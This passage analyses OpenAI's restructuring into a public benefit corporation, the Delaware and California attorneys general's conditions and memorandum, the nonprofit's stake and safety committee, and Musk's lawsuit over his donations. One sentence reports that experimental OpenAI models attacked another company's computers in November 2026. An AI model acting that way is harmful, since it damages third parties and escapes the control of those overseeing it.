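OpenAI published its plan on 27 December 2024. A new public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would own part of the PBC but have only a minority shareholder's powers, as the campaign group Not For Private Gain explained in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

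Like the health insurers of the 1990s, OpenAI proposed to exchange a charity's control of a business for money. This would also have ended most public supervision of the business, because attorneys general supervise charities and a public benefit corporation (PBC) is not a charity. If a PBC's directors ignored the public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, only shareholders could sue them over it, and Delaware generally requires that those shareholders together own at least 2% of the company.

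OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) explains why OpenAI wanted to restructure. Many potential investors had refused to put money into a company without ordinary shares, and those who did invest had made OpenAI promise to change its structure soon. Meanwhile, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in a year and Google $75 billion. These facts also gave the attorneys general a strong bargaining position, because OpenAI might have lost the investment while waiting for the verdict in a lawsuit, even if it would eventually have won.

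### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Nonprofits, law professors and former employees had been petitioning both attorneys general to stop its original plan. Jennings attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by herself and Bonta, and OpenAI's lawyers mentioned talks with both offices and with civic leaders.

OpenAI may have had another motive, since a board that nobody else can replace protects the current managers as well as the mission. In February Elon Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, a bid that OpenAI's lawyers called a "pretextual 'gambit'" to disrupt its fundraising. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from that month that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover.

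Under the revised plan, the nonprofit would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time. OpenAI's existing company had put the mission ahead of profit, but a PBC's directors must balance its public benefit against shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain objected in a letter that month that directors would no longer have to put the mission first.

Suppose Helen Marsh's library owned most of a bookshop and chose the bookshop's directors. If the law required those directors to weigh the other investors' profits against readers' needs, the library could not easily accuse them of breaching a duty when they raised prices, though it could still replace them.

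OpenAI's lawyers argued that the revised plan was no longer a "conversion", so the health insurers' cases did not apply. This argument had some merit, because the insurers' charities had given up control. Their argument that those cases depended on health care statutes was weaker, because Blue Cross of California had also insisted that no statute applied, and its whole stake in WellPoint still went to charity.

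Jennings's office spent the next few months studying the revised plan with outside lawyers and Moelis & Company, an investment bank. The office wanted to keep the safety mission ahead of profit, keep the nonprofit in control, and make sure the nonprofit received a fair stake and access to OpenAI's technology.

During the review, the two attorneys general also wrote to OpenAI's board about the safety of its products. MLex, a legal news service, quoted them as writing that ensuring AI's safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that they would enforce it. This was an ambitious reading of charity law, which usually lets directors decide how to pursue a charity's purpose. Still, a technology that did serious harm could hardly benefit all of humanity, so a court might accept the argument in an extreme case.

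OpenAI gave California formal notice of the recapitalization on 10 and 13 October. Bonta's office signed a memorandum with the nonprofit on 27 October. On 28 October, Jennings issued her statement of no objection and OpenAI closed the deal.

### What the Foundation received

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged its old interests for 26% of OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI valued this stake at about $130 billion, which implies the whole company was worth $500 billion. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All now own ordinary shares with no cap on returns.

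In January 2025 the press had reported a stake of about $30 billion for the nonprofit. OpenAI's valuation was rising quickly, so this would have been between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. The final stake was much larger, but the nonprofit also gave up its right to all profits above the caps. Whether this was a good exchange for the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns.

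A rough calculation shows why. In 2023 the nonprofit's ordinary stake was reportedly about 2%. Leaving aside the timing of payments, new investors and the warrant described below:

old terms = 2% of profits up to the caps + all profits above the caps

new terms = 26% of all profits

Suppose the caps totaled $1 trillion. If the company earned $1 trillion in total, the nonprofit would get $20 billion on the old terms and $260 billion on the new ones. If the company earned $3 trillion, the nonprofit would get about $2 trillion on the old terms and $780 billion on the new ones. It would get the same amount on either terms if total profits were about 1.3 times the caps. OpenAI has not disclosed how large the caps were in October 2025, though Judge Gonzalez Rogers later put them above $250 billion.

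On these assumptions, the Foundation gains if OpenAI is an ordinary success and loses heavily if AI makes it one of the most profitable companies in history. OpenAI had designed the caps for that second outcome.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later, which makes up for some of this loss. It pays out only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, an average of about 16.6% a year. Suppose a share cost $100 at the closing and the warrant covered one million shares at $1,000 each. The warrant would be worth $500 million if the share price in 2040 were $1,500, but nothing if it were $990.

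OpenAI did not disclose how many shares the warrant covers, although the Foundation later valued its rights to additional shares at $26.8 billion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards fast growth, which could sway the Foundation when it decides whether to delay a product.

Some critics thought the Foundation should have received far more. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had held most of the rights to the company's future profits. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, he thought a fair exchange would have left it with more than half the shares. That estimate depends on the possibility of enormous profits. The Foundation's 26% is generous compared with what the petitioners had expected the nonprofit to receive for the foreseeable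 future, which was at most 2% of profits.

Outsiders cannot determine whether the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit because Jennings did not announce Moelis's figures. Maryland's insurance commissioner had published Blackstone's valuation range for CareFirst, so anyone could see how far WellPoint's offer fell short. In California, Bonta relied on OpenAI's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit.

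### The California memorandum

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has 28 numbered paragraphs. The first 21 come under the heading "Representations", which are statements of fact that the other side relies on. They are also promises, because the words "It is therefore agreed" introduce them. The state can argue that it had no reason to stay out of court if a representation is false, and it can ask a judge to order OpenAI to keep a promise it has neglected.

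The table classifies the memorandum's main paragraphs by their wording. The memorandum itself does not classify them and lists no remedies, so the remedies in the table come from ordinary contract and charity law.

| Paragraph | Content | Kind of commitment | What the state could do after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The Foundation's board alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them | Representation about the new structure | Ask a court to restore the power, or withdraw its non-objection and sue |
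| 3 | The PBC and the Foundation have the same mission | Representation about the new structure | The same |
| 5 | The Foundation's directors act for its mission and public beneficiaries, with loyalty and care | Duty, which Delaware law already imposed | Sue the directors, and ask a court to remove them |
| 8 | The PBC's directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Representation about the PBC's certificate | Ask a court to make the Foundation restore the rule or enforce it |
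| 9 to 11 | A Foundation committee can approve or halt releases | Duty to sign a contract, representation about the committee's powers, and promise of notice if they change | Ask a court to enforce the committee's powers |
| 14 | Within a year, a second director serves only on the Foundation's board | Duty with a deadline | Ask a court to order the change |
| 18 | OpenAI's directors and executives meet the attorney general's staff regularly | Duty | Ask a court to order the meetings, or subpoena the information |
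| 19 | The Foundation gives 21 days' notice of certain changes | Promise of notice | Ask a court to delay a change until the state has reviewed it |

### Control of the company

The Foundation can choose the PBC's directors because it holds a special class of shares, Class N. Under paragraph 2, it has this power only as long as it keeps those shares, and its board decides when, "if ever", to give them up. No paragraph forbids the board from giving them up.

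If the board proposed giving up the shares, California could argue that this was a change of control and required notice. It could also cite the Kirby decision to argue that the step clearly threatened the charity's goals. A single sentence in the memorandum could have prohibited this, but without one the state would have to prove the threat in court.

Other shareholders can also remove directors. Under the PBC's certificate, they need a two-thirds vote and cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months, Not For Private Gain reports. The Foundation holds 26%, so if every ordinary share carries one vote, holders of about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to agree. Removal is therefore unlikely for now, but it would become easier if the company issued many new shares and the Foundation's percentage fell.

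The Foundation has a veto over the PBC's most important changes. Under paragraph 7, the PBC needs its written approval to change the mission, sell material assets or create most kinds of new voting shares. The state has no veto. Paragraph 19 entitles the attorney general only to 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the PBC's mission
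- a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The 21 days do not start until the notice includes all the material facts, and the Foundation has to pay for any experts the state hires to review it. Pennsylvania's attorney general obtained an injunction in the Hershey case in about three weeks, so California would probably have time to get to court. But Delaware spent more than a year on the recapitalization, and California would have much less time than that to understand the deal. California does not have to hurry when a nonprofit health plan wants to convert, because the plan cannot go ahead without a state official's approval.

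Paragraph 3 has a similar gap. It makes the two missions identical and keeps the Foundation's existing mission in place "as of the Recapitalization", but does not require the Foundation to keep it afterwards. The notice requirement covers changes to the PBC's mission and does not mention the Foundation's. The board rewrote the nonprofit's purpose on its own in 2020. To change it now, the board would probably have to change both missions and notify the state, because paragraph 3 requires them to match.

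### Safety decisions

Paragraph 8 answers part of the campaigners' objection from May. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. For example, if a new model passed OpenAI's tests by a narrow margin and a three-month delay for further tests would cost $1 billion in sales, the directors would have to disregard that loss, although they could weigh a similar loss in an ordinary business decision.

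The rule's value depends on what counts as a safety and security issue, which the memorandum does not define. The rule covers every decision of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, but it is less clear whether it covers decisions that executives treat as commercial and never send to the committee. Not For Private Gain expressed regret that the rule does not expressly extend to other areas where profit and the mission can conflict, such as lobbying.

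Directors could also use the mission to justify competitive decisions. A director who accepts the Charter's argument for staying at the cutting edge could sincerely vote to release a risky model so that OpenAI does not fall behind.

Under paragraph 9, the Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation and oversees how the whole group develops and releases models. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. Paragraph 11 confirms that the committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own standards. The state must receive advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not set a minimum notice period.

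Paragraph 10 bars the committee's chair from serving on the PBC's board. The first chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He can attend all the PBC board's meetings and receives the information its directors get. The committee's three other members, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, also sat on the PBC's board, so they had duties to the company whose products the committee could stop on the Foundation's behalf.

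OpenAI has not published the documents that detail the committee's power. They include a board resolution of 15 September 2024 and the contract with the PBC, which California was to receive. The committee's power to halt a "release" is explicit, but the memorandum leaves unclear whether its oversight of "development" includes a power to stop the company from training or testing a model internally.

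### Directors and information

Paragraph 5 adds little to the law, but it puts OpenAI's agreement in writing, so the Foundation could no longer plausibly tell a California court that its directors owed nothing to the public. Under paragraph 6, the board must also make the Foundation carry out the charitable purpose in its certificate.

Paragraph 14 required that, within a year, one director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. Most of the Foundation's eight directors could still serve on the PBC's board too. Paragraph 21 requires those who serve on both to take annual training on keeping the two roles separate, provided by the PBC's own compliance officer and outside lawyers.

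The overlap also weakens one of the Foundation's otherwise best terms. Under paragraph 13, the PBC must give the Foundation the staff, technology and research access it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A committee that wanted ten full-time safety researchers could therefore get them over the company's objection, but only if directors who also run the company voted to request them.

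Under paragraph 18, members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee meet the attorney general's staff twice a year, and senior PBC executives meet the staff quarterly. Paragraph 17 requires the PBC to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, although Delaware does not require PBCs to report publicly. The report could help people outside government, who otherwise learn about the Foundation mainly from its tax returns.

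### Enforcing the memorandum

California would take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, under paragraph 24. Only the nonprofit and the attorney general are parties, even though many of the promises concern what the PBC will do. If the PBC failed to publish its annual report, the state would sue the nonprofit, which would have to use its control to make the PBC comply. A lawyer for one of OpenAI's for-profit subsidiaries signed the memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf.

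The memorandum does not provide for a fine or for reversing the recapitalization if OpenAI breaks a promise. Under paragraph 22, the attorney general agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information and omitted nothing material. If OpenAI had misled him, he could argue that the agreement no longer bound him and challenge the recapitalization. But a judge would be reluctant to cancel shares that investors had since bought and sold in good faith.

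In paragraph 28, the attorney general "expressly reserves all rights and waives none", so he can still investigate the Foundation, sue its directors or ask a court to remove them. He can also use laws unrelated to charities. In November 2026, after experimental OpenAI models had attacked another company's computers, the California attorney general filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws.

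### Delaware's conditions

Jennings's conditions match most of California's, often word for word. They include control by the Foundation, an identical mission, safety decisions based only on the mission, a committee that can halt releases, and a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. Delaware also receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

California has a signed agreement that names a court, while Delaware issued a statement that its attorney general, Jennings, would not object to the restructuring, on the condition that OpenAI kept its commitments. If OpenAI broke them, Jennings could argue that the condition had failed and sue under her common-law power over charities. She told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". A lawyer in her office called the OpenAI Charter, which includes the promise to stop competing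 with certain rivals and help them, "one of the key concessions that we got".

That concession may be weaker than it sounds, because neither California's paragraph 4 nor the PBC's certificate prevents OpenAI from rewriting the Charter. Paragraph 4 requires the PBC to publish the Charter and identifies the text by its web address.

Bonta also obtained a commitment in paragraph 1, which Delaware had no reason to want, that OpenAI will keep both headquarters in California, subject to its boards' duties. Several of the memorandum's opening clauses praise OpenAI's contribution to jobs and tax revenue in the state, which recalls the Pennsylvania attorney general's defence of local jobs in the Hershey case. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but people outside California gain nothing obvious from the location of its headquarters. The commitment does help enforcement, because a charity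 that stays in California remains under the state's supervision.

### The critics' case

Most criticism concerned the overlap between the two boards. When the deal closed, Kolter was the only one of the Foundation's eight directors who did not also sit on the PBC's board. OpenAI said that sharing directors would "avoid fragmented governance". In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said she saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest". A director who votes for a delay as a member of the Foundation's committee may also have to explain the lost revenue to the PBC's shareholders.

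Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" and saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had already urged both states to reject a $100 billion stake for the nonprofit, on the grounds that OpenAI had been acting as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. The board's brief dismissal of Sam Altman that month was at least an attempt to impose the nonprofit's values, and some evidence against Weissman's view has emerged since. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance.

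People who saw some value in the committee still worried about its independence. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told CalMatters that the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal, but that its effect would depend on who joined it and how close they were to OpenAI. Steven Adler, who had led a product safety team at OpenAI, wanted a body that was not influenced by profits. Part-time directors would also need staff to examine a company with thousands of employees. The memorandum allows the Foundation to ask for staff but does not require it to.

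The nonprofit also lost rights over AGI. Altman had told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had not extended to AGI. Fortune reported that under the agreement Microsoft and OpenAI announced with the recapitalization, Microsoft keeps access until 2032 even if OpenAI builds AGI. An independent panel must now verify any claim to have built it. The Foundation can still halt an AGI model on safety grounds, but it no longer has a separate right to decide how such a model is used or who profits from it. The memorandum does not address this change.

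The critics had different priorities. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted OpenAI to transfer its charitable assets to an independent organisation, as Blue Cross of California had done. Not For Private Gain focused more on keeping the nonprofit in charge of the technology. An independent charity with $130 billion and no special shares would have met the coalition's main demand but had no power to stop a dangerous release. The final deal kept that power but left it with people the coalition did not trust.

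### The case for the deal

Defenders of the outcome can point to OpenAI's December 2024 plan, which would have left the nonprofit with a minority stake and no say over safety. Ten months later, the nonprofit had several times as much money, the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a committee that could halt releases. The attorneys general achieved this without filing a lawsuit. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware praised the outcome in *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025) for keeping a nonprofit in control while giving the company the flexibility to compete.

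Even Not For Private Gain called the result "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal, though it said the restructuring still conflicted with OpenAI's mission. It also said the states might supervise OpenAI more closely in practice than before. They had always been able to investigate the nonprofit, but now they had specific promises to check and regular meetings at which to ask about them.

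A lawsuit would have been risky. OpenAI would have argued that Delaware law applied instead of stricter California precedents such as *Holt*. A judge might also have decided that directors could reasonably sell control at a fair price because they needed capital to pursue the mission. The states would then have had no special shares, committee or meetings. The settlement also took effect immediately, while a trial and appeals could have lasted for years as the technology advanced.

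The strength of this defence depends on what the deal is compared with. In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped to lead Not For Private Gain's campaign, said he thought the outcome was a lot better than the December 2024 plan, but "in some sense a catastrophe" compared with what OpenAI's founders had promised in 2015. The attorneys general were choosing between the deal and a lawsuit, so the December plan is the fairer baseline for judging their bargaining. A court deciding whether the directors had served the charity would be more likely to compare the deal with the structure they gave up, in which the mission came before profit in every decision.

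The states could probably have asked for more without risking the whole agreement. They could have barred the nonprofit from giving up its Class N shares without taking away anything OpenAI had openly promised investors, since OpenAI was saying publicly that the nonprofit would stay in control. Requiring that a majority of Foundation directors have no seat on the PBC's board would have been a larger concession, but it would have addressed the most common objection.

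Changing the terms is harder now that OpenAI has its new structure. In a 2026 statement published by the Economic Security Project, EyesOnOpenAI called on Bonta to "revisit his agreement". But under paragraph 27, neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent. Bonta would therefore have to either persuade OpenAI to accept stricter terms or show in court that it had broken the existing ones or breached its duties under charity law.

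## Musk v. Altman: a donor's suit

While the attorneys general negotiated with OpenAI, Elon Musk was trying to stop the restructuring in court. Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He claimed that his gifts had created a charitable trust whose terms required OpenAI to stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, so the trial ended without a decision on whether the trust existed.

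### The gifts and the emails

Musk's gifts included quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020, according to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. OpenAI (2025) put the total charitable contributions it received from 2016 to 2020 at $133.2 million in a court filing, so Musk supplied a little under 30% of them.

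Meyer (2025) pointed out in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail* that nobody drew up a contract or a gift agreement. Musk therefore had to find his two terms in emails, conversations and OpenAI's founding documents.

The most important emails date from September 2017, when the founders were arguing about how to raise more money than donors would give. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever seemed to favour a for-profit affiliate. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow". On 20 September he told the others to do something on their own or continue as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI board member who worked for Musk.

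Brockman's private notes, which Musk's lawyers obtained during the case, were less reassuring. That September he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" After a meeting with Musk in November, he wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a social purpose. He did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a b-corp three months later, "then it was a lie". He also thought converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

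The notes are good evidence that Brockman misled Musk but weaker evidence of a trust, which depends on the terms Musk attached when he gave the money. According to OpenAI, Musk stopped his $5 million payments in August 2017, a month before the emails. After he left the board, he gave just under $10 million more, all of it for rent. A donor cannot add conditions to a gift after making it, so the emails could have restricted only the later, smaller part of his money.

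### The injunction ruling of March 2025

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024, then dropped the case in June, the day before a hearing. He sued again in federal court on 5 August 2024 and eventually made 26 claims. Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed many of them, including those Musk had no standing to bring on the nonprofit's behalf because he was no longer one of its directors. She let the claim about his own gifts proceed.

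In November 2024 Musk asked the judge to block OpenAI's conversion until the trial. In deciding whether to grant such an injunction, a judge considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether he would otherwise suffer harm that a court could not repair, which side the balance of fairness (the "equities") favours, and what the public interest requires. In the federal courts of the western states, a strong showing on one factor can make up for a weaker one on another.

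Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction on 4 March 2025. She wrote that it was "a toss-up" whether the gifts had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She found the emails "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence it had sought Musk's money on these terms. But she also saw evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself.

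She wrote that if a trust did exist, the equities "would certainly tip towards plaintiffs", and that preventing a breach would be in the public interest. Altman and Brockman had made "foundational commitments" not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves, so she saw nothing unfair in keeping OpenAI in its existing form for a short time. She offered an autumn 2025 trial on this claim.

Several law professors read the ruling as bad news for OpenAI. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford took the judge to mean that "there might well be a charitable trust" and that the conversion plan might well have a serious flaw, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). Michael Dorff of UCLA called the ruling "a big win" for Musk, Meyer reported. OpenAI's directors could be personally liable if they went ahead with the conversion and a court later found it illegal.

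*A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a pseudonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a non-lawyer, gives a more cautious reading. It points out that Gonzalez Rogers called the other three factors "derivative of, and dependent on, the first". She discussed fairness and the public interest because the test required it, and each time she wrote "if a trust was created". This reading fits her words better. Almost anyone would agree that breaking a charitable trust is harmful, but that does not show that Musk had created one.

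Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School doubted that he had. She compared a donor to a parent who cannot decide whether a grown child goes into social justice or investment banking. Without a binding contract, she told Meyer, a donor cannot stop a nonprofit from converting. Her view may be too strict, because a charitable trust does not require a contract. It does, however, require clear evidence that the donor meant to impose a binding term.

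Dorff was right, though, that a pending trial made it riskier for OpenAI to give up nonprofit control. OpenAI dropped that plan two months later, but the attorneys general were also pressing it at the time, so nobody can tell how much the lawsuit contributed.

### Whether a donor can sue

In October 2025 OpenAI asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Gonzalez Rogers could grant it only if OpenAI was entitled to win even with all the disputed evidence read in Musk's favour. She refused on 15 January 2026. Her order contains the case's most detailed reasoning about charity law, much of it about whether Musk had standing.

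The traditional rule was against Musk. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Trusts*, published in 1959, expressly says that the settlor, the person who creates a charitable trust, cannot sue to enforce it. Section 94 of the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, from 2012, adds the settlor to those who can sue. The institute said it made the change to honour donors' reasonable expectations and improve enforcement.

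OpenAI argued that no California court had accepted the change. The California Supreme Court relied on the older Restatement in *Holt*, and a federal judge has to apply a state's law as it is, without predicting how it might develop. In OpenAI's view, California donors can sue only if they have a reversionary interest, meaning a right to take the donated property back. Musk had told the court he had no such right.

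Gonzalez Rogers thought that California courts update their trust law along with the Restatement, without needing to adopt it phrase by phrase. She cited the 2022 Narcotics Anonymous decision, in which the California Court of Appeal looked to section 94. OpenAI fairly replied that the case concerned people who might benefit from a trust and did not discuss donors.

A closer precedent was *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*, a 2005 decision of the California Court of Appeal. A donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), on the condition that it support basic research. If UCLA did not meet the gift's conditions, the money would go to another medical school. The donor sued because UCLA had not appointed anyone qualified. UCLA argued that only the attorney general could enforce the gift, but the court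 disagreed.

OpenAI argued that the *L.B. Research* donor had a reversionary interest, so the case was consistent with its rule. Gonzalez Rogers answered that the money would have gone to another school, not back to the donor. She seems right, but the case helps Musk less than she suggested. The donor there had a written agreement that set out the conditions and what would happen if UCLA broke them. Musk had no such agreement, and two federal judges in Los Angeles had already read *L.B. Research* narrowly.

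### Money that passed through other charities

Musk gave most of the $38 million through intermediaries. At first he gave to YC.org, OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, a charity that accepted tax-deductible gifts for OpenAI before OpenAI had its own tax exemption. Later he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes a tax deduction immediately and later advises the fund where to send the money, but the fund owns the money and may legally ignore the advice.

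Suppose one of Helen Marsh's neighbours puts $50,000 into a fund at Fidelity. Two years later the neighbour asks Fidelity to send the money to the library, and tells the librarian it is for children's books. If the library spends it on a new roof and the neighbour sues, the library can reply that Fidelity gave it the money.

OpenAI argued that Musk had given up the money in return for a tax deduction, so the real donors were Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org, which had imposed no conditions. It said that no court had ever let someone who gave through a donor-advised fund sue the charity that ultimately received the money. Courts in Virginia and Nevada had rejected suits by donors against the funds themselves, and in OpenAI's view Musk was one step further removed.

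It relied mainly on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*. Philip Pinkert complained that Schwab's fund charged excessive fees, which left less money for him to direct to charities. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that he had no standing because he had kept a right to advise on which charities received money, but not on fees.

Gonzalez Rogers saw three differences between Musk's case and *Pinkert*. Musk was suing the charity that received the money, not the fund. He relied on his right to advise, which he had used. And the trial judge in *Pinkert* had distinguished that case from *L.B. Research* because Pinkert's gifts carried no restriction, whereas Musk said his did. She added that under the rule OpenAI proposed, far fewer people could enforce a large share of charitable gifts.

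That last concern is serious. Donor-advised funds handle a lot of American giving, and Fidelity has little reason to sue a library over a roof. But her reliance on the right to advise is less convincing, because that right let Musk suggest where the money went but did not obviously give him a say in how OpenAI used it years later. OpenAI's lawyers also pointed out that Musk could not have made the funds attach binding conditions, so his terms would have to come from a separate understanding with OpenAI.

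### A gift that matches the mission

OpenAI's other main argument was that Musk's two terms merely restated its own mission. Under the Third Restatement, a gift to a charity for its general purposes does not create a trust, while a gift for a specific purpose does. OpenAI argued that everything Musk cited as a condition already appeared in its certificate, its Charter or other public documents. Every donor gives on the understanding that a charity will follow its certificate, so if that understanding were enough to create a trust, every donor could sue.

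OpenAI also had evidence from its accounts. Charities must report restricted gifts, and federal tax instructions define a restriction as more specific than the purposes in a charity's founding documents. OpenAI's tax returns and audited accounts reported no restricted gifts. Musk had access to them and did not object.

Gonzalez Rogers found no precedent that required a donor to add something to the charity's mission. She cited a Restatement example in which a gift to a university or hospital "to support medical research" creates a trust, even though research is already central to the hospital's work. In her view, Musk could likewise give to a nonprofit, open-source organisation on the condition that it stay that way. Whether he had done so was a question for trial.

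The hospital donor who chooses research restricts a gift much more than a donor who gives to OpenAI on the condition that it remain a nonprofit. The hospital could otherwise spend the money on beds or a car park, whereas OpenAI's certificate already barred private gain. The open-source term is a better candidate for a real restriction, because the certificate's own open-source promise was heavily qualified. If Musk could prove that OpenAI had accepted an unconditional version of that promise, he would have had a commitment beyond the one in the certificate.

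The distinction matters more for who can sue than for what OpenAI owed. Under the rule in the Queen of Angels case, OpenAI would still have had to use a general gift for its mission, but the attorney general would have had to enforce that duty.

The order also kept Microsoft in the case on a claim that it had knowingly helped OpenAI break its duties. In 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that others could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

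### Three weeks in Oakland

The trial began in Oakland at the end of April 2026. A jury of six women and three men heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026).

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, repeatedly told the jury that "you can't steal a charity". Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that he compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. Musk testified that he had lent OpenAI his time, money and reputation. Molo questioned Brockman about the "morally bankrupt" entry in his notes. He also spent hours on the board's dismissal of Altman in 2023, which he said cast doubt on Altman's honesty and commitment to the mission.

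Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI. When they refused, they said, he stopped funding it, tried to merge it into Tesla and left it to fail. He sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had founded a competitor, xAI. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his gifts had carried no conditions, and that it had restructured because competing with Google DeepMind was so expensive, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

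Both accounts can be partly true, because a donor may have attached a condition to his gifts and still have been willing to drop it if he ended up in charge. But Musk's interest in a for-profit OpenAI made it harder to believe that staying a nonprofit had been a firm condition. According to the Daily Journal's summary of his account, he left because his co-founders wanted to start a for-profit and would not give him a fair share of it.

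After the verdict, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said that all the evidence except Musk's testimony supported OpenAI. That overstates his case, because neither Brockman's notes nor Scott's email supported OpenAI.

The jurors began deliberating on the morning of 18 May and took less than two hours. They unanimously found that Musk had brought his claim for breach of charitable trust too late. They reached the same conclusion about his claim for unjust enrichment, in which he accused OpenAI of unfairly keeping the benefit of his gifts. The claim against Microsoft failed along with these two. The verdict did not cover two fraud claims that had still been listed for trial in April.

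The jury's role was only advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have reached a different conclusion, but she accepted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims. Michigan Public quoted her as saying, "I think there's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding."

### When the clock started

A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. Each period starts when the plaintiff discovers the wrong or has good reason to suspect it. If a donor hears that Marsh's library plans to sell its books, her time to sue starts running before the books are gone.

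Musk sued on 5 August 2024, so his trust claim was late if its limitations period began before 5 August 2021, and his unjust enrichment claim was late if its period began before 5 August 2022. The table shows the main events that a court might have treated as the start of these periods.

| Date | Event | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Musk demands a commitment to the nonprofit; he later testified that he began to suspect a swindle that year | September 2020 |
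| August 2018 | Altman sends Musk draft terms for the for-profit company, OpenAI LP | August 2021 |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces OpenAI LP; Musk asks Altman to make clear that he has no financial interest in it | March 2022 |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announces its $1 billion investment | July 2022 |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment and says publicly that Microsoft has captured OpenAI | September 2023 |
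| 2022 | Musk concludes, by his account at trial, that OpenAI is a for-profit business worth $20 billion | 2025 |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion | January 2026 |

OpenAI argued that Musk discovered the alleged wrong in 2017, or 2019 at the latest. According to the January order, Musk said he discovered its full extent in 2023, while FindLaw reported that he put the discovery in 2022. Either of Musk's dates would have made the trust claim timely.

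Musk's best argument was that OpenAI had changed gradually and had not told him everything. In March 2019 Altman wrote to him that investors in the new company "should never expect a profit". Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told him how high the profit caps were, or that the nonprofit was transferring nearly all its assets. For that reason she had twice refused to dismiss the case as late and left the jury to decide whether Musk had sued in time.

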